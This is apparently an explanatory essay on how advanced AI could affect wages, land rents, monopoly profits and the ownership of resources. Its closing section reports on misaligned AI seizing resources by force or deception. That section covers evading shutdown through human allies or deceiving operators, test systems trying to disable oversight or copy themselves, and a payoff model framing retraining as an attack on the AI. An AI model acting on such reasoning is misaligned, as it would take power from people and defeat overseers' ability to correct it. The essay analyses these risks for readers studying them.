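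Prices fall too, so a wage of 10 cents may be less bad than it looks. When compute rents at $1 an hour, a unit of software costs one cent, so an hour of care still buys 10 units, just as it did at $50. But the person can buy less of the things that take more than compute to produce, such as food and housing. If machines made these cheap as well, a tiny wage might be enough. How people fare depends on whether compute stays scarce and whether AI bids up the price of the land and energy that people need.

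### Whether compute stays scarce

Readers objected that compute would become so cheap that comparative advantage wouldn't matter. Smith replied that it would matter however abundant compute became. He argued that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society spends more on AI's most valuable uses, so the opportunity cost of using AI for anything else keeps rising.

He is right that comparative advantage survives, as the last row of the table illustrates, but it is much less clear that the opportunity cost keeps rising. The total value of compute can grow enormously while the value of one more hour falls, because there are so many more hours. In Restrepo's basic model, if the supply of compute sets the pace of automation, the value of an extra unit falls as compute accumulates and then settles at a constant. It keeps rising only in the version where AI also does science and continues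 to improve technology.

Smith also points out that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, a pattern known as Rock's Law, while energy prices have changed little. He infers that something specific to chip-making, rather than energy, limits the supply of compute. That may be true, but a more expensive factory can still make cheaper compute if its chips do many more calculations, as has happened for decades.

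Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. The wage ceiling depends on the price of renting compute and how much compute the job takes, so cheaper chips and better programs both lower it. If AI care became cheaper at the same rate, a ceiling of $5 an hour would drop below 40 cents in one year and to about 3 cents in two. But the 13-fold figure comes from tests in math, science and games of skill, and there is no good reason to expect the cost of physical care to fall at the same rate.

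The number of AI workers is still limited. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on the most advanced models. That is far fewer than the world's eight billion people, although agents can work around the clock. With efficient open models, the same memory could run billions of agents. Smith's condition therefore seems likely to hold for a few years in work that only the best models can do, but it seems doubtful in work that cheaper models can do.

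### Competition for land and energy

Smith himself identifies the weakest point in his argument. A limit on compute holds back only AI, but people need energy too. If energy were the only limit on making more compute, AI's owners could bid up the price of energy until ordinary people couldn't afford fuel or food. When he republished the essay in 2026, Smith clarified that good wages depend on some limit that applies to AI but not to people. He now favors laws to stop data centers from using too much of the land and energy that humans need.

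In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, Steve Newman objects that Smith's argument is no longer economic, because it starts with a principle of trade and ends up relying on governments not to let people starve. Newman hopes governments wouldn't let that happen, but he regards whether they would as a political question.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, explains how such a fall could happen without anyone breaking a law or a contract. By subsistence he means the bare minimum a person needs to stay alive. He uses a standard equation for output:

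Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

where Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labor, K is equipment and buildings, and W is land. The exponents add up to 1, and in a competitive market each is the share of income that goes to that input. The wage is what one more worker adds to output. Barnett defines AGI as technology that can replace human workers in all tasks, so every AI worker counts as an addition to L.

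Suppose that labor receives 60 percent of income, the owners of equipment 30 percent and landowners 10 percent. These shares are only for illustration. The equation then gives the following results:

| What grows 1,000-fold | New wage as a share of the old | Improvement in technology needed to restore the wage |
|---|---|---|
| Labor only | 6% | 16-fold |
| Labor and equipment | 50% | 2-fold |
| Labor, equipment and land | 100% | None |

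The first row shows Barnett's short-run worry. AI workers could multiply as fast as the hardware they run on, and the world's stock of compute doubles every few years, while doubling the American railroad network would take far longer. The last row shows a common reason for optimism. If everything doubles, the economy is like two Earths side by side, with twice the output and the same wages. The second row shows Barnett's long-run case, because investment can't create more land.

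He thinks faster innovation could make up for these losses for many years, even after companies deploy AGI widely. But he doesn't think innovation can continue forever. Growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, each additional AI worker lowers the wage.

In the past, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because workers died and the resulting labor shortage pushed wages back up. If AI can do all the work, wages can fall as low as the cost of running an AI worker, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person.

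Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. The argument makes such a fall plausible but gives little support for these dates. Limits that bind after 30,000 years of slow growth would matter in the next century only if AI sped up innovation enough to bring the economy close to them. A fall within 20 years would more likely come from a shortage of equipment, though AI would also help build more of it. Trammell and Korinek (2023) review such models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and conclude that wages could rise or fall, depending on how important natural resources are, what kind of technology people develop, and whether doubling all inputs would double output.

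Barnett's equation also implies that land becomes less affordable even when wages don't fall. In the second row, total output and land rents both grow 500-fold while the wage halves, so land becomes 1,000 times as expensive relative to an hour's pay. Better technology doesn't change this ratio, because in this equation it raises wages and rents by the same proportion. If the land that feeds a person initially costs 1 percent of that person's wage, it ends up costing ten times the wage. People could then live on their pay only if farming needed less than a tenth as much land. The effect would be smaller if landowners' share of income fell, which might happen if technology makes it easy to do without land.

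### When resources are worth more than labor

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, makes a related argument about trade in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He is answering people who think that AI far more capable than humans would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so for an AI that could collect all of it, sparing Earth's portion would be like the businessman Bernard Arnault giving away $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault can easily afford this, but he doesn't give $77 to everyone who asks.

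Humanity might offer to pay for the sunlight, which Yudkowsky compares to selling Arnault a cookie for $77. Even if the cookie is worth $77 to Arnault, he won't pay that much if he can buy one for less elsewhere. To pay for the sunlight, people would have to use it to make something the AI valued more than anything it could make itself with the same sunlight.

Yudkowsky accepts the standard theory of trade and gives an example in which it works. In Freedonia it takes 6 hours to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. In Sylvania either batch takes 10 hours. Freedonia makes both goods faster, but both countries still gain from trade. If each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns, trade reduces Freedonia's work from 26 hours to 25 and Sylvania's from 50 to 45.

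But this calculation assumes that the Sylvanians will go on living where they are. Suppose their land could support Freedonian workers equally well. In the 45 hours that Sylvanians take to make 45 hotdogs, Freedonians would make 75, so a landowner who cared only about output would rather rent to Freedonians. The theory compares different uses of a worker's time, but not different uses of the food and land that keep the worker alive.

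How people fare depends largely on who owns the land. If people own it and the AI economy has to rent it from them, they benefit from the land being worth more than their labor. In the second row of Barnett's table, if output was originally 100, with 60 going to workers and 10 to landowners, human workers end up with 30 and landowners with about 5,000. People as a group become much richer, as Restrepo argues, but someone who owns no land earns half as much and faces much higher rents.

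Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore holds only if people own nothing or AI systems can take resources without paying. Whether AI would do that depends on its goals and power, which trade theory doesn't cover.

### Whether people would be easy to replace

Maxwell Tabarrok, in *AGI will not make labor worthless*, argues on different grounds that human work will keep its value. He thinks people and AI will be imperfect substitutes, so more AI will make human work more productive. Each person can take over some work and free AI for what it does best. He points out that over the past three centuries, population growth and better transport and communication have put the average worker in competition with tens or hundreds of millions more people. Many of these new competitors were better at every task, yet the incomes of less skilled workers rose. He also says workers have received 50 to 60 percent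 of output for at least 200 years, even though machines now do almost all the tasks that people did in 1800.

This is good evidence that competition from more capable workers doesn't have to lower wages. But those workers needed to eat as much as anyone else, so they had no reason to accept pay below subsistence. AI might cost much less to keep running. One commenter on Tabarrok's essay notes that AI only has to be plentiful and cheaper than keeping a person alive to make human work nearly worthless. Tabarrok's historical evidence also comes from a period when there were always some tasks that people could do and machines couldn't. He acknowledges in a follow-up that higher wages are not guaranteed.

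Another commenter gives the example of professional chess players, who still have jobs although computers play much better and more cheaply. Like examples from other sports, this is evidence only that humans can keep jobs where customers want a human.

Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* gives the example of a radiologist who lets AI interpret images but still talks to patients and judges whether an abnormality needs treatment. But the AI in this example can do only part of the job, while Smith considers AI that can do all of it. The essay *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that even today, many workers may not have the judgment or inside knowledge to be useful partners for AI.

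Accepting low wages might not be enough to get a person hired, either. Newman points out that explaining a task to a person could take longer than having an AI do it, and that most jobs use valuable inputs which an AI might use better. Suppose a delivery van costs $100 a day to run. If an AI driver brings in $300 a day with it and a human driver brings in $90, the van's owner loses money on the human even if the human works for free. A reader replied to Newman that people would still find work, because AI would be so busy with research that it would be very expensive to hire. This could make up for a human being slow, but it can't make up for wasting equipment like the van, unless that equipment is plentiful or there is useful work that needs little of it.

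Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living today. Charles Dillon, quoted in a comment on Tabarrok's essay, observes that about 20 percent of people in Africa don't get enough food and about a billion can't afford a healthy diet. All of them have a comparative advantage in something. After a discussion with Krier, Dillon wrote in *If it can be done by AI, it probably will be* that comparative advantage matters little if AGI is capable and cheap enough. But he called this a thought experiment about the extreme case and built a model of the labor market to study what might happen before AI reaches that point.

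### Living on something other than wages

Barnett emphasizes that his forecast is about wages, and that people could still live well on investments, government payments or charity. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go further, arguing that full automation would probably make most people vastly better off even as wages collapsed. They wrote this for Mechanize, a company whose business is automating work, so they have an interest in the conclusion. The conclusion is still consistent with the models, in which total income grows enormously. But the models don't show who would receive that income, and people with only their labor to sell would have to depend on others.

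Supporting humans need not take a large share of resources. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Growing food takes much more energy than the body uses, but an economy hundreds of times larger than today's could supply that too. However, those who control the resources might not choose to spend them this way.

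Smith expects governments to intervene by taxing AI's owners or limiting how much energy AI can use, because societies don't seem to let most people starve while a few own everything. Two of his examples make this less reassuring. Agribusiness uses most of the water in the Colorado River, sometimes leaving nearby households short. In India in the late 1800s, growing crops for sale probably worsened a famine that killed millions. In both cases resources went to richer buyers far away, and in India the government failed to prevent mass death. Voters in a democracy have more power over their government than colonial subjects did, but they would need to keep that power after their labor had lost most of its value. Barnett, though optimistic overall, doesn't rule out that people could eventually lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, when they could no longer live on their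 wages.

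## AI as one input among many: how much a monopolist could take

The main economic objection to the income claim starts from the point that people who can't live on their wages could still do well if they own something the AI economy has to pay for. An AI system might design a better drug than any chemist could, but other people would still own the laboratory, the power station and the patient records. A regulator would have to approve the drug, and hospitals would have to buy it. The AI's owner can only charge for its work, and customers can refuse to pay more than it is worth to them.

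The strongest form of the objection applies even to a monopolist whose AI is better than people at everything. Suppose an economy produces 100 without AI and 150 with it. If the monopolist charged more than 50 in total, its customers would be better off producing without AI, so they keep at least 100 of the 150.

This limit gets weaker as AI gets more useful. If AI raises output to 1,000, the company could charge up to 900 and leave everyone else no worse off than before. So anyone who concludes that others would keep most of the value has to give another reason why the company can't charge the full amount. The usual reason is that a seller who charges everyone the same price has to keep it low enough to attract customers who value the product less. How much of the value customers keep then depends on how their demand responds to the price.

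### Where the objection comes from

In a mailing-list post, *Re: The Singularity and Nanotechnology*, the economist Robin Hanson (1996) argued that physical production is only one of a firm's costs, since firms also have to invent products, retool for them and market them. He was replying to someone who thought that machines able to build things molecule by molecule would make trade between distant producers pointless.

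Hanson (1999) argued in *Dreams of Autarky* that futurists tend to expect too much self-sufficiency. He estimated that manufacturing accounted for about 15 percent of GDP and its physical equipment for about 5 percent, and nanotechnology could directly make only the equipment cheaper. He was equally skeptical of a "local singularity", in which one small group improves its technology so quickly that it takes over everything. Designing smaller chips, for example, keeps getting harder, and the industry has kept up because a richer world can spend more on the problem. The essay is about dependence between producers, though, and doesn't discuss what a monopolist could charge.

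Hanson came closer in a 2008 exchange of blog posts with Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He listed factors that determine how far the best competitor in a new technology pulls ahead of the rest. One was interdependence. When firms need inputs from each other, the winner's suppliers also gain. This contains the main idea of the objection, but Hanson doesn't derive the size of the suppliers' share in the list.

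### What a monopolist keeps

Suppose that demand for AI follows the equation

P = 100 − Q

where P is the price in dollars and Q is the number of units sold, and that an extra unit costs nothing to supply. The monopolist earns P × Q, which is highest when it sells 50 units at $50 each. Its profit is $2,500. The buyers would have paid between $50 and $100 for each of those units, so they gain half of 50 × 50, or $1,250. Another $1,250 goes to nobody, because there are 50 more units that people would have valued but that the monopolist doesn't sell.

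In this case, the seller gets twice as much as the buyers. Suppose instead that demand has a constant elasticity of 2, so a 1 percent rise in price cuts sales by about 2 percent. An example is Q = 40,000/P², with a cost of $10 a unit. The most profitable price is the cost times ε/(ε − 1), where ε is the elasticity, so the monopolist charges $20 and sells 100 units. It earns a profit of $1,000, and the buyers gain $2,000.

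With any constant elasticity ε above 1, the buyers gain ε/(ε − 1) times as much as the monopolist, so they gain more. This is the best case for the objection, and it fits AI as one input among many. Demand for AI has an elasticity of 2 when output grows with the square root of the amount of AI, because the other inputs stay fixed. In the example, output is worth $4,000. Half pays for AI, including the cost of running it, and half goes to the owners of the other inputs.

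The seller may be able to vary its price. If it knew what each unit was worth to each customer and could charge exactly that, it would take the full $5,000 in the first example and the buyers would gain nothing. Such perfect price discrimination is an extreme case, but an AI company whose software does much of a customer's work might learn a lot about what that work is worth.

A monopolist can also make AI scarce on purpose. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* points out that computers do a huge number of tasks but make up a small share of the economy because their services are so cheap. In the weak-links models, the same happens to AI as long as some essential task stays with people. In the earlier example with two tasks, 99 units of compute could do only the first, and workers received 1.96 of the 1.98 in output. That result assumes that the owners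 of compute compete. If a single company owned all 99 units and charged one price, it would earn the most by renting out just one. Output would fall to 1, and the company and the workers would get 0.50 each. The company would earn about 25 times as much as if it rented out everything, and the workers would lose about three-quarters of their pay.

### When AI replaces the worker

In all these examples, customers value each additional unit of AI less than the one before. If AI does exactly what a worker does, a monopolist could take nearly all of the gain, because every employer would pay roughly the wage. A speaker in *The most important conversation in economics we risk getting wrong* gives the example of someone who earns $500 a week. If OpenAI were a monopolist, it could rent out a replacement for $499. If the replacement costs, say, $10 a week to run, OpenAI gains $489 and the employer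 gains $1.

The speaker concludes that one company would own nearly all of GDP, but admits to overstating this a little. The owners of land and equipment would at first keep what they already receive, and the monopolist would take what used to go to workers. If labor receives 60 percent of income, that share is enough to make the income claim true, even though production needs many inputs the monopolist doesn't own.

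Competition reverses the result. If a second company can run an equally good system for $10, the two will undercut each other until the price is close to $10. The employer then gains about $490, and if employers also compete, much of that reaches consumers as lower prices.

| | Seller's part of the possible gain | Buyers' part | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = 100 − Q, one price | 50% | 25% | 25% |
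| Constant elasticity of 2, one price | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Perfect price discrimination | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| AI replaces a $500 worker at $499 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Same AI, several competing sellers | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The table leaves out the worker, who loses the $500 job whether the price of AI is $499 or $10. Competition between AI companies is therefore a reason to doubt that their owners would take most income, but it doesn't protect labor's share. The one-input objection is reassuring only for workers who also own land, shares or some other input, or who gain enough from lower prices.

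The $499 price also depends on the wage staying at $500. If millions of workers lost their jobs, many would accept less. Once they were willing to work for $300, no employer would pay $499 for an AI system, and the monopolist would have to charge less than $300. Employers would then gain at least $200 for every job, at the workers' expense.

### AI from a foreign monopolist

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, include this fall in wages in a model of a country that buys its AI from abroad. One sector adopts AI and stops employing unskilled workers. These workers move to the other sector, where their numbers push down the wage. The monopolist can charge a usage fee for each unit of output and an access fee for each firm. The highest usage fee that firms will accept is

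m × (F/(F + φ))^(1/(σ − 1)) − s

where m is what a unit would cost a firm that went back to the old method, s is the cost of the skilled labor it needs even with AI, F is a fixed fee that all firms pay at home, φ is the access fee, and σ measures how readily customers switch between firms' products.

For example, suppose the old method uses $60 of skilled labor and $40 of unskilled labor per unit. Without an access fee, the monopolist can charge up to $40, the cost of the replaced workers. That cost depends on wages after other firms have adopted AI, so the limit is lower than the original wage bill. If σ is 3 and the monopolist adds an access fee equal to F, the highest usage fee at the same wages drops to about $11.

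This is why Athey and Scott Morton think regulating one fee isn't enough. If a government capped the usage fee at $11, the monopolist could make up for it by charging firms for access. A higher access fee also makes running a firm more expensive, so fewer firms survive and consumers have less choice. The monopolist usually charges the most that firms will pay, unless higher fees would shrink the country's income so much that its customers spent far less.

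In standard models, expensive AI protects the workers it would replace, because firms use less of it. In this model, firms adopt AI completely or not at all, so a slightly higher fee doesn't bring back any jobs, but it raises prices and sends more money abroad. This can harm the displaced workers a second time, which Athey and Scott Morton call "double harm".

The money leaves the country because the model assumes that foreigners own the AI. If the shareholders live in the country, their profits are part of national income. Athey and Scott Morton suggest that the model may still be a useful approximation when those profits don't circulate widely. In either case, being a customer doesn't guarantee a good part of the gain in this model.

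They also raise a problem for the basic limit on what a monopolist can charge, which depends on what customers could produce without AI. A country that stops making something may lose the skills and suppliers it would need to start again. Take the economy that produces 100 without AI and 150 with it. If it could later produce only 50 without AI, the monopolist could take up to 100 of the 150. This seems likely to happen in any trade where people stop training because AI does the work.

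### Competition among AI developers

How much of this applies depends on whether several companies will sell AI of similar quality. When the first draft of *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) circulated in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. Fourteen months later, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking based on users' preferences, and users would prefer OpenAI's best model to Google's only about 55 percent of the time. OpenAI had also cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 percent in less than 20 months.

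Korinek and Vipra described this as close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of nearly identical products undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of serving one more customer. New companies could also enter the market. Elon Musk's xAI had a top-three model within 17 months of its founding. Meta, which makes its money from advertising, gave its models away for anyone to run on their own computers.

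This is good evidence that an early lead in AI can disappear quickly, but competition this fierce may not last. A price that covers only the cost of running a model doesn't pay for training it. If two companies each spend $10 billion on training and then sell at running cost, both lose the $10 billion, and eventually one will probably leave the market or both will stop undercutting each other.

Korinek and Vipra expect economies of scale and scope to push the AI market toward concentration, because they let a company spread its costs over more customers and more uses. They also worry about market tipping, in which a leader's advantage reinforces itself, and vertical integration, in which one company owns several stages of production. They point out that if AI could do any work, the market for AI models would be the entire economy. Market concentration would then bring political power as well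 as profit. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, likewise considers competition policy a critical tool for preventing AI from causing extreme inequality.

Ownership could also become more concentrated among the companies that use AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, start from Friedrich Hayek's argument that no central planner could run an economy, because people on the spot hold much of the necessary knowledge. For example, a café manager knows what her neighborhood likes to eat. If she owns the café, she has a strong reason to learn more, since the knowledge will still earn her money if she falls out with the chain it belongs to. But if AI can learn the same things from sales records, the chain can own both the café and the knowledge, and coordinate all its branches.

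In their model, central ownership is certain to produce more when

λ > 1 + 3α

where λ is how many times more productive a manager's effort becomes when headquarters directs the assets together, and α is the fraction of her effort's productivity that she could get on her own. If α is 0.2, central ownership is better whenever coordination makes her effort more than 1.6 times as productive. It can also be better below that point. Before AI, the manager's knowledge could keep this from happening, because the café was worth little to headquarters without it.

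Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less independence for local managers. They consider the early evidence largely consistent with this, though the studies they cite don't cover AI that could do all cognitive work. If they are right, companies will no longer have to pay local people for local knowledge. But the gains could go to a supermarket chain that rents its AI from another company, so the prediction doesn't imply that AI companies will own everything.

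Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, describes a public dispute in August 2026 over the possibility that one AI company might own everything. The investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that, according to people he trusted, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that "Anthropic might be the only private company in the world at some point." Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump on AI and a critic of Anthropic, pointed out that Amodei hadn't addressed the claim directly in his own reply.

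Amodei did write that AI naturally tends to concentrate economic power, because training and running powerful models takes so much compute, but he said this is very different from saying that only one or a few companies will exist. He also argued that freely available models solve only part of the problem, since they need compute too. Baker's account is weak evidence of what Amodei believes, because it is second-hand and Anthropic denies it, and even an accurate quotation would be weak evidence about whether such an outcome is possible.

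### Owners of scarce complements

Catalini, the first author of the verification paper discussed earlier, responded to the dispute with an essay arguing that Anthropic will never be the only company. He thinks most of the value of AI will go to whoever owns the scarce things needed to use it, mainly because AI models are hard to protect and easy to learn from. Competitors can catch up, and freely available models turn last year's best AI into a cheap commodity. He argues that the developers of railways and other earlier technologies also lost most of the value to others.

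Chips and data centers are scarce now, but Catalini expects high prices to attract investment in more of them. He thinks the more durable advantages will include distribution, proprietary data, and the ability to use AI in the real world and learn from the results. For example, a hospital might combine a free model with its own records and match the best commercial system on the tasks it cares about at a lower cost, so it would have little reason to pay a large markup. Catalini expects the market to split between ordinary AI services, metered like electricity, and specialized ones for which customers pay much more.

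AI companies can respond by moving into their customers' industries. Catalini reports that they are already expanding into finance, health, law and accounting, and are taking an interest in making chips. He thinks this will partly backfire, because a law firm whose AI supplier becomes a competitor has a good reason to switch to a free model. He also expects governments to limit private power in the most valuable uses, such as cyber operations, because they can demand access to a company's AI or nationalize it. But he says strict regulation could favor the largest AI companies by making compliance too expensive for smaller ones.

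It is hard to know in advance which complement will be scarce. Pierre Azoulay, Josh Krieger and Abhishek Nagaraj predict in a paper that whoever controls data and compute will control the AI economy. The economist Joshua Gans agrees with them that the models themselves will be hard to keep exclusive, but he doubts their prediction about data and compute. In the 1990s, he and many others expected the owners of the cables that reached people's homes to win the internet economy, and regulators worked hard to stop them. The main winner was Google, which didn't exist when the worrying started. It won by solving the internet's biggest problem, finding anything useful. Gans says he doesn't know what the equivalent problem is for AI.

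Gans's example weakens Catalini's particular predictions but supports his broader point that inventing a technology and profiting from it are different things. Both arguments rely on technologies that couldn't produce their own complements. A cable can't invent a search engine, and a steam engine can't manage a cotton mill. AI that could do nearly every economic task might be able to produce its own complements.

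### Buying, building and taking the other inputs

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model divides the gains from cooperation using the Shapley value, a rule that gives each party the average of what it adds to every group that could form. If nothing can be produced unless an AI developer, a chipmaker, a power company and a landowner all take part, each gets a quarter of the gains, however capable the AI is.

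Now suppose the AI gets good enough for its developer to make equally good chips at no extra cost. The chipmaker no longer adds anything, and the developer's share rises to a third. If the developer can also generate its own power, it gets half, because only the landowner still has something it needs. This case is idealized, but it illustrates how much the one-input objection depends on AI being unable to supply the other inputs. The objection should be strongest in the near future, when AI companies need nearly everything from others, and weakest if the full capability claim is true.

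Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an extreme case, an imaginary company called UberTool. It keeps its best tools to itself and uses them to make better tools, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. UberTool would still need customers, and if households' demand looked like the first example above, households would get a quarter of the possible gain and UberTool half.

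Hanson doubted that any company could do this. He pointed to Douglas Engelbart, whose team invented the computer mouse and a working hypertext system in the 1960s and explicitly aimed to use its tools to build better ones. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and its tools never made it radically productive. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

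Yudkowsky expected AI systems to face more barriers to trading improvements, because their designs have so little in common. But he argued that even if several of them did trade, they might agree to take resources from people together. AI systems' dependence on each other protects people only if those systems also need something from people, and they might not.

A company can also buy the inputs it can't make. Suppose all the world's assets are worth five times its annual output, and an AI monopolist has a quarter of that output left over to invest each year. In 20 years it could spend the value of all today's assets, even without counting the returns on its purchases. Other people would also be saving and building, and many would refuse to sell, so it probably wouldn't end up with everything. But every sale would give it control of another asset, such as a mine or a power station, even if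 the seller got a fair price and became rich.

For this reason, the objection answers the income claim much better than the control claim. Prices determine how much people receive for what they own, but people can still sell their assets or let AI decide how to use them.

Prices also matter only while someone enforces property rights. In the 2008 debate, Carl Shulman argued that once other people's labor was worth less than the cost of keeping them alive, a group with much better technology would no longer have a selfish reason to trade with them or tax them rather than rob them. He was discussing computer copies of human minds, but the argument applies equally to other AI.

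Shulman also expected governments to step in, because the technology would upset the military balance and cause permanent mass unemployment. He thought an American or Chinese president who understood this would nationalize any company about to release it. If that happened, the price the company could have charged would no longer matter much.

Hanson answered that he saw no reason this technology would make war more likely than any other big cost-lowering improvement would. Most conflicts in modern societies, he wrote, take place within systems of peace and property, where the winners rarely hurt others much by spending their gains. But he accepted that a winning group that saw itself in a total war might turn its breakthrough into an overwhelming military advantage.

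## Whether capable AI systems would seize resources by force or deception

An AI system that could take a power station by force or deception wouldn't have to outbid anyone for it. This way of gaining control of resources therefore doesn't depend on wages or prices.

The argument that capable AI systems would seize resources by force or deception has two parts, one about motive and one about means. Both concern misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend.

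### Why resources help with most goals

The argument from motive starts from the observation that a few things help with almost any goal. A system trying to prove theorems can prove more with more compute, and one trying to raise a shop's sales can do more with more money. Neither can keep working towards its goal if somebody switches it off. Money, compute and security are therefore instrumental goals, things an agent seeks because they help with something else. The argument doesn't assume that AI systems would be greedy or hate people.

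The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made an early version of this argument in 2008. He expected any sufficiently advanced AI system to protect itself, improve itself, keep others from changing its goals, and acquire resources. *AI rights for human safety*, by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, summarizes his list. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). It is usually called instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same instrumental ones. Joe Carlsmith's work on power-seeking AI concentrates on systems that have advanced capabilities, can make plans, and understand their strategic situation.

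Two agents can come into conflict over resources even if their goals seem compatible. Grace imagines one agent that wants everything to be red and another that wants everything to be a cube. A world of red cubes would satisfy both, but if each project might fail for lack of energy, the two agents are rivals. AI systems and people could become rivals in the same way, since people also need energy.

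Developers train an AI system by rewarding it for doing what they want, but it can learn a different goal. In one case, a system got points for hitting targets along a boat race course. It learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. This is good evidence that training can go wrong, but the behavior is far from a plan to acquire the world's resources. More capable systems have come somewhat closer in tests, where some tried to disable their oversight or copy themselves elsewhere when they learned that developers would replace them.

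### Strength in numbers

In the Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky considers how AI systems could overthrow humanity. He assumes that they coordinate to do so and doesn't address why they would. Bostrom and others had argued that AI much more intelligent than people could win by inventing new weapons or manipulating everyone. Karnofsky thinks that AI only as capable as a person working remotely could also win, because there would be so many copies of it.

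His estimate relies on the fact that training an AI system takes far more compute than running it. Anyone who can train one can therefore run a huge number of copies. Using figures based on a report by Cotra, he assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that each copy then needs 10¹⁴ operations a second:

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The compute that trained the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is about 6 percent of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves. Karnofsky thinks the number of copies could quickly reach billions, because they could earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run on less of it.

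If each copy needed 100 times as much compute, the same hardware could run only 3 million copies. But 300 million seems plausible, since it isn't far from Epoch AI's estimate of 33 million to 171 million agents on the most advanced models through 2027. It is less clear that each copy could do everything a remote worker can.

It also matters how many of the copies would take part. Grace points out that much of AI's work might not be directed at any goal, and that most of the rest might go to the tasks people assigned. If only one copy in a thousand worked against people, 300,000 out of 300 million would rebel, and people would have the others to help stop them. But copies of the same system have the same training, so they may well share the same flaw. Salib and Goldstein note that if the copies have identical goals and can coordinate, they are best thought of as a single decision-maker. In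 that case, either almost none or almost all of them might rebel.

The obvious defense is to switch off the servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder, but he expects a large population of AI systems to find a way around it, perhaps by getting human allies to rent servers for them or by deceiving the company that runs them about what they are doing. He also expects some warning signs, but points out that people in revolutions can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. These replies are reasonable, but they are less well supported than his estimate of the number of copies, and his conclusion depends on them at least as much.

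### When taking pays better than trading

An AI system that could win a conflict still might not want to start one. Suppose that all the world's resources are worth 100 to it, that it would get T by remaining peaceful, and that a failed attempt would cost it 40. If p is its chance of success, an attempt is worth 100p − 40(1 − p) on average. Seizure therefore pays if

p > (T + 40)/140

| Value of peace to the AI system (T) | Chance of success above which seizure pays |
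|---|---|
| 5 | 32% |
| 60 | 71% |
| 95 | 96% |

T measures how much the AI system values what it would have, which can differ greatly from its share of the world's resources. With the same small amount of compute, T might be 95 for a system whose only goal is to run one warehouse well and less than 1 for a system that can always use more.

The chance of success and the consequences of failure are mostly empirical questions, about things like computer security and who controls the weapons. Whether developers will build systems that plan toward goals, and how often training will go wrong, are also empirical questions. The main assumptions about goals are that more resources would always help, that the system cares about the distant future, and that its copies all want the same thing. These are much harder to test because nobody can yet reliably check what goals an AI system has. AI Impacts'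 *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* likewise treats the argument as a matter of quantities, such as how much badly motivated AI there is and how easily it could cause destruction.

If people have nothing to offer except trade, T might be very low. The essay *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives the example of a person who needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI system needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers, the person saves 10,000 joules and the AI system saves 10. But the AI system could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules the person spent on one.

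The person's energy is therefore worth 1,000 times as much to the AI system as the trade. If the AI system would lose only the trade by failing, it would gain on average from attempting seizure whenever its chance of success was above 1 in 1,000. According to the essay, even a 1 in 50,000 chance would be enough, but that seems to leave out the value of the lost trade. Comparative advantage gives the AI system a reason to trade with people who already have some other protection, but it doesn't protect them from seizure.

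Countries rarely face such a strong temptation. Most of a country's value is in its people, whom an invader would have to win over, and its infrastructure, which an invader would have to rebuild. And hardly any country is better than its neighbors at everything. An AI system that didn't need human workers would lose much less by destroying the human economy.

### Legal rights for AI

Salib and Goldstein want to raise T by law. An AI system is currently its owner's property, and an owner who discovered that it had the wrong goals would probably shut it down or retrain it. Such a system would gain nothing from peace, and a failed rebellion would leave it no worse off. In the formula, T and the loss from failure would both be zero, so any chance of success would make rebellion worthwhile. Threatening to punish the system wouldn't deter it, because it would have nothing to lose.

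They model this as a game in which each side can either attack the other or leave it alone. Shutting an AI system down or retraining it counts as an attack by people. The numbers are only illustrative:

| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | AI 3,000, people 3,000 |

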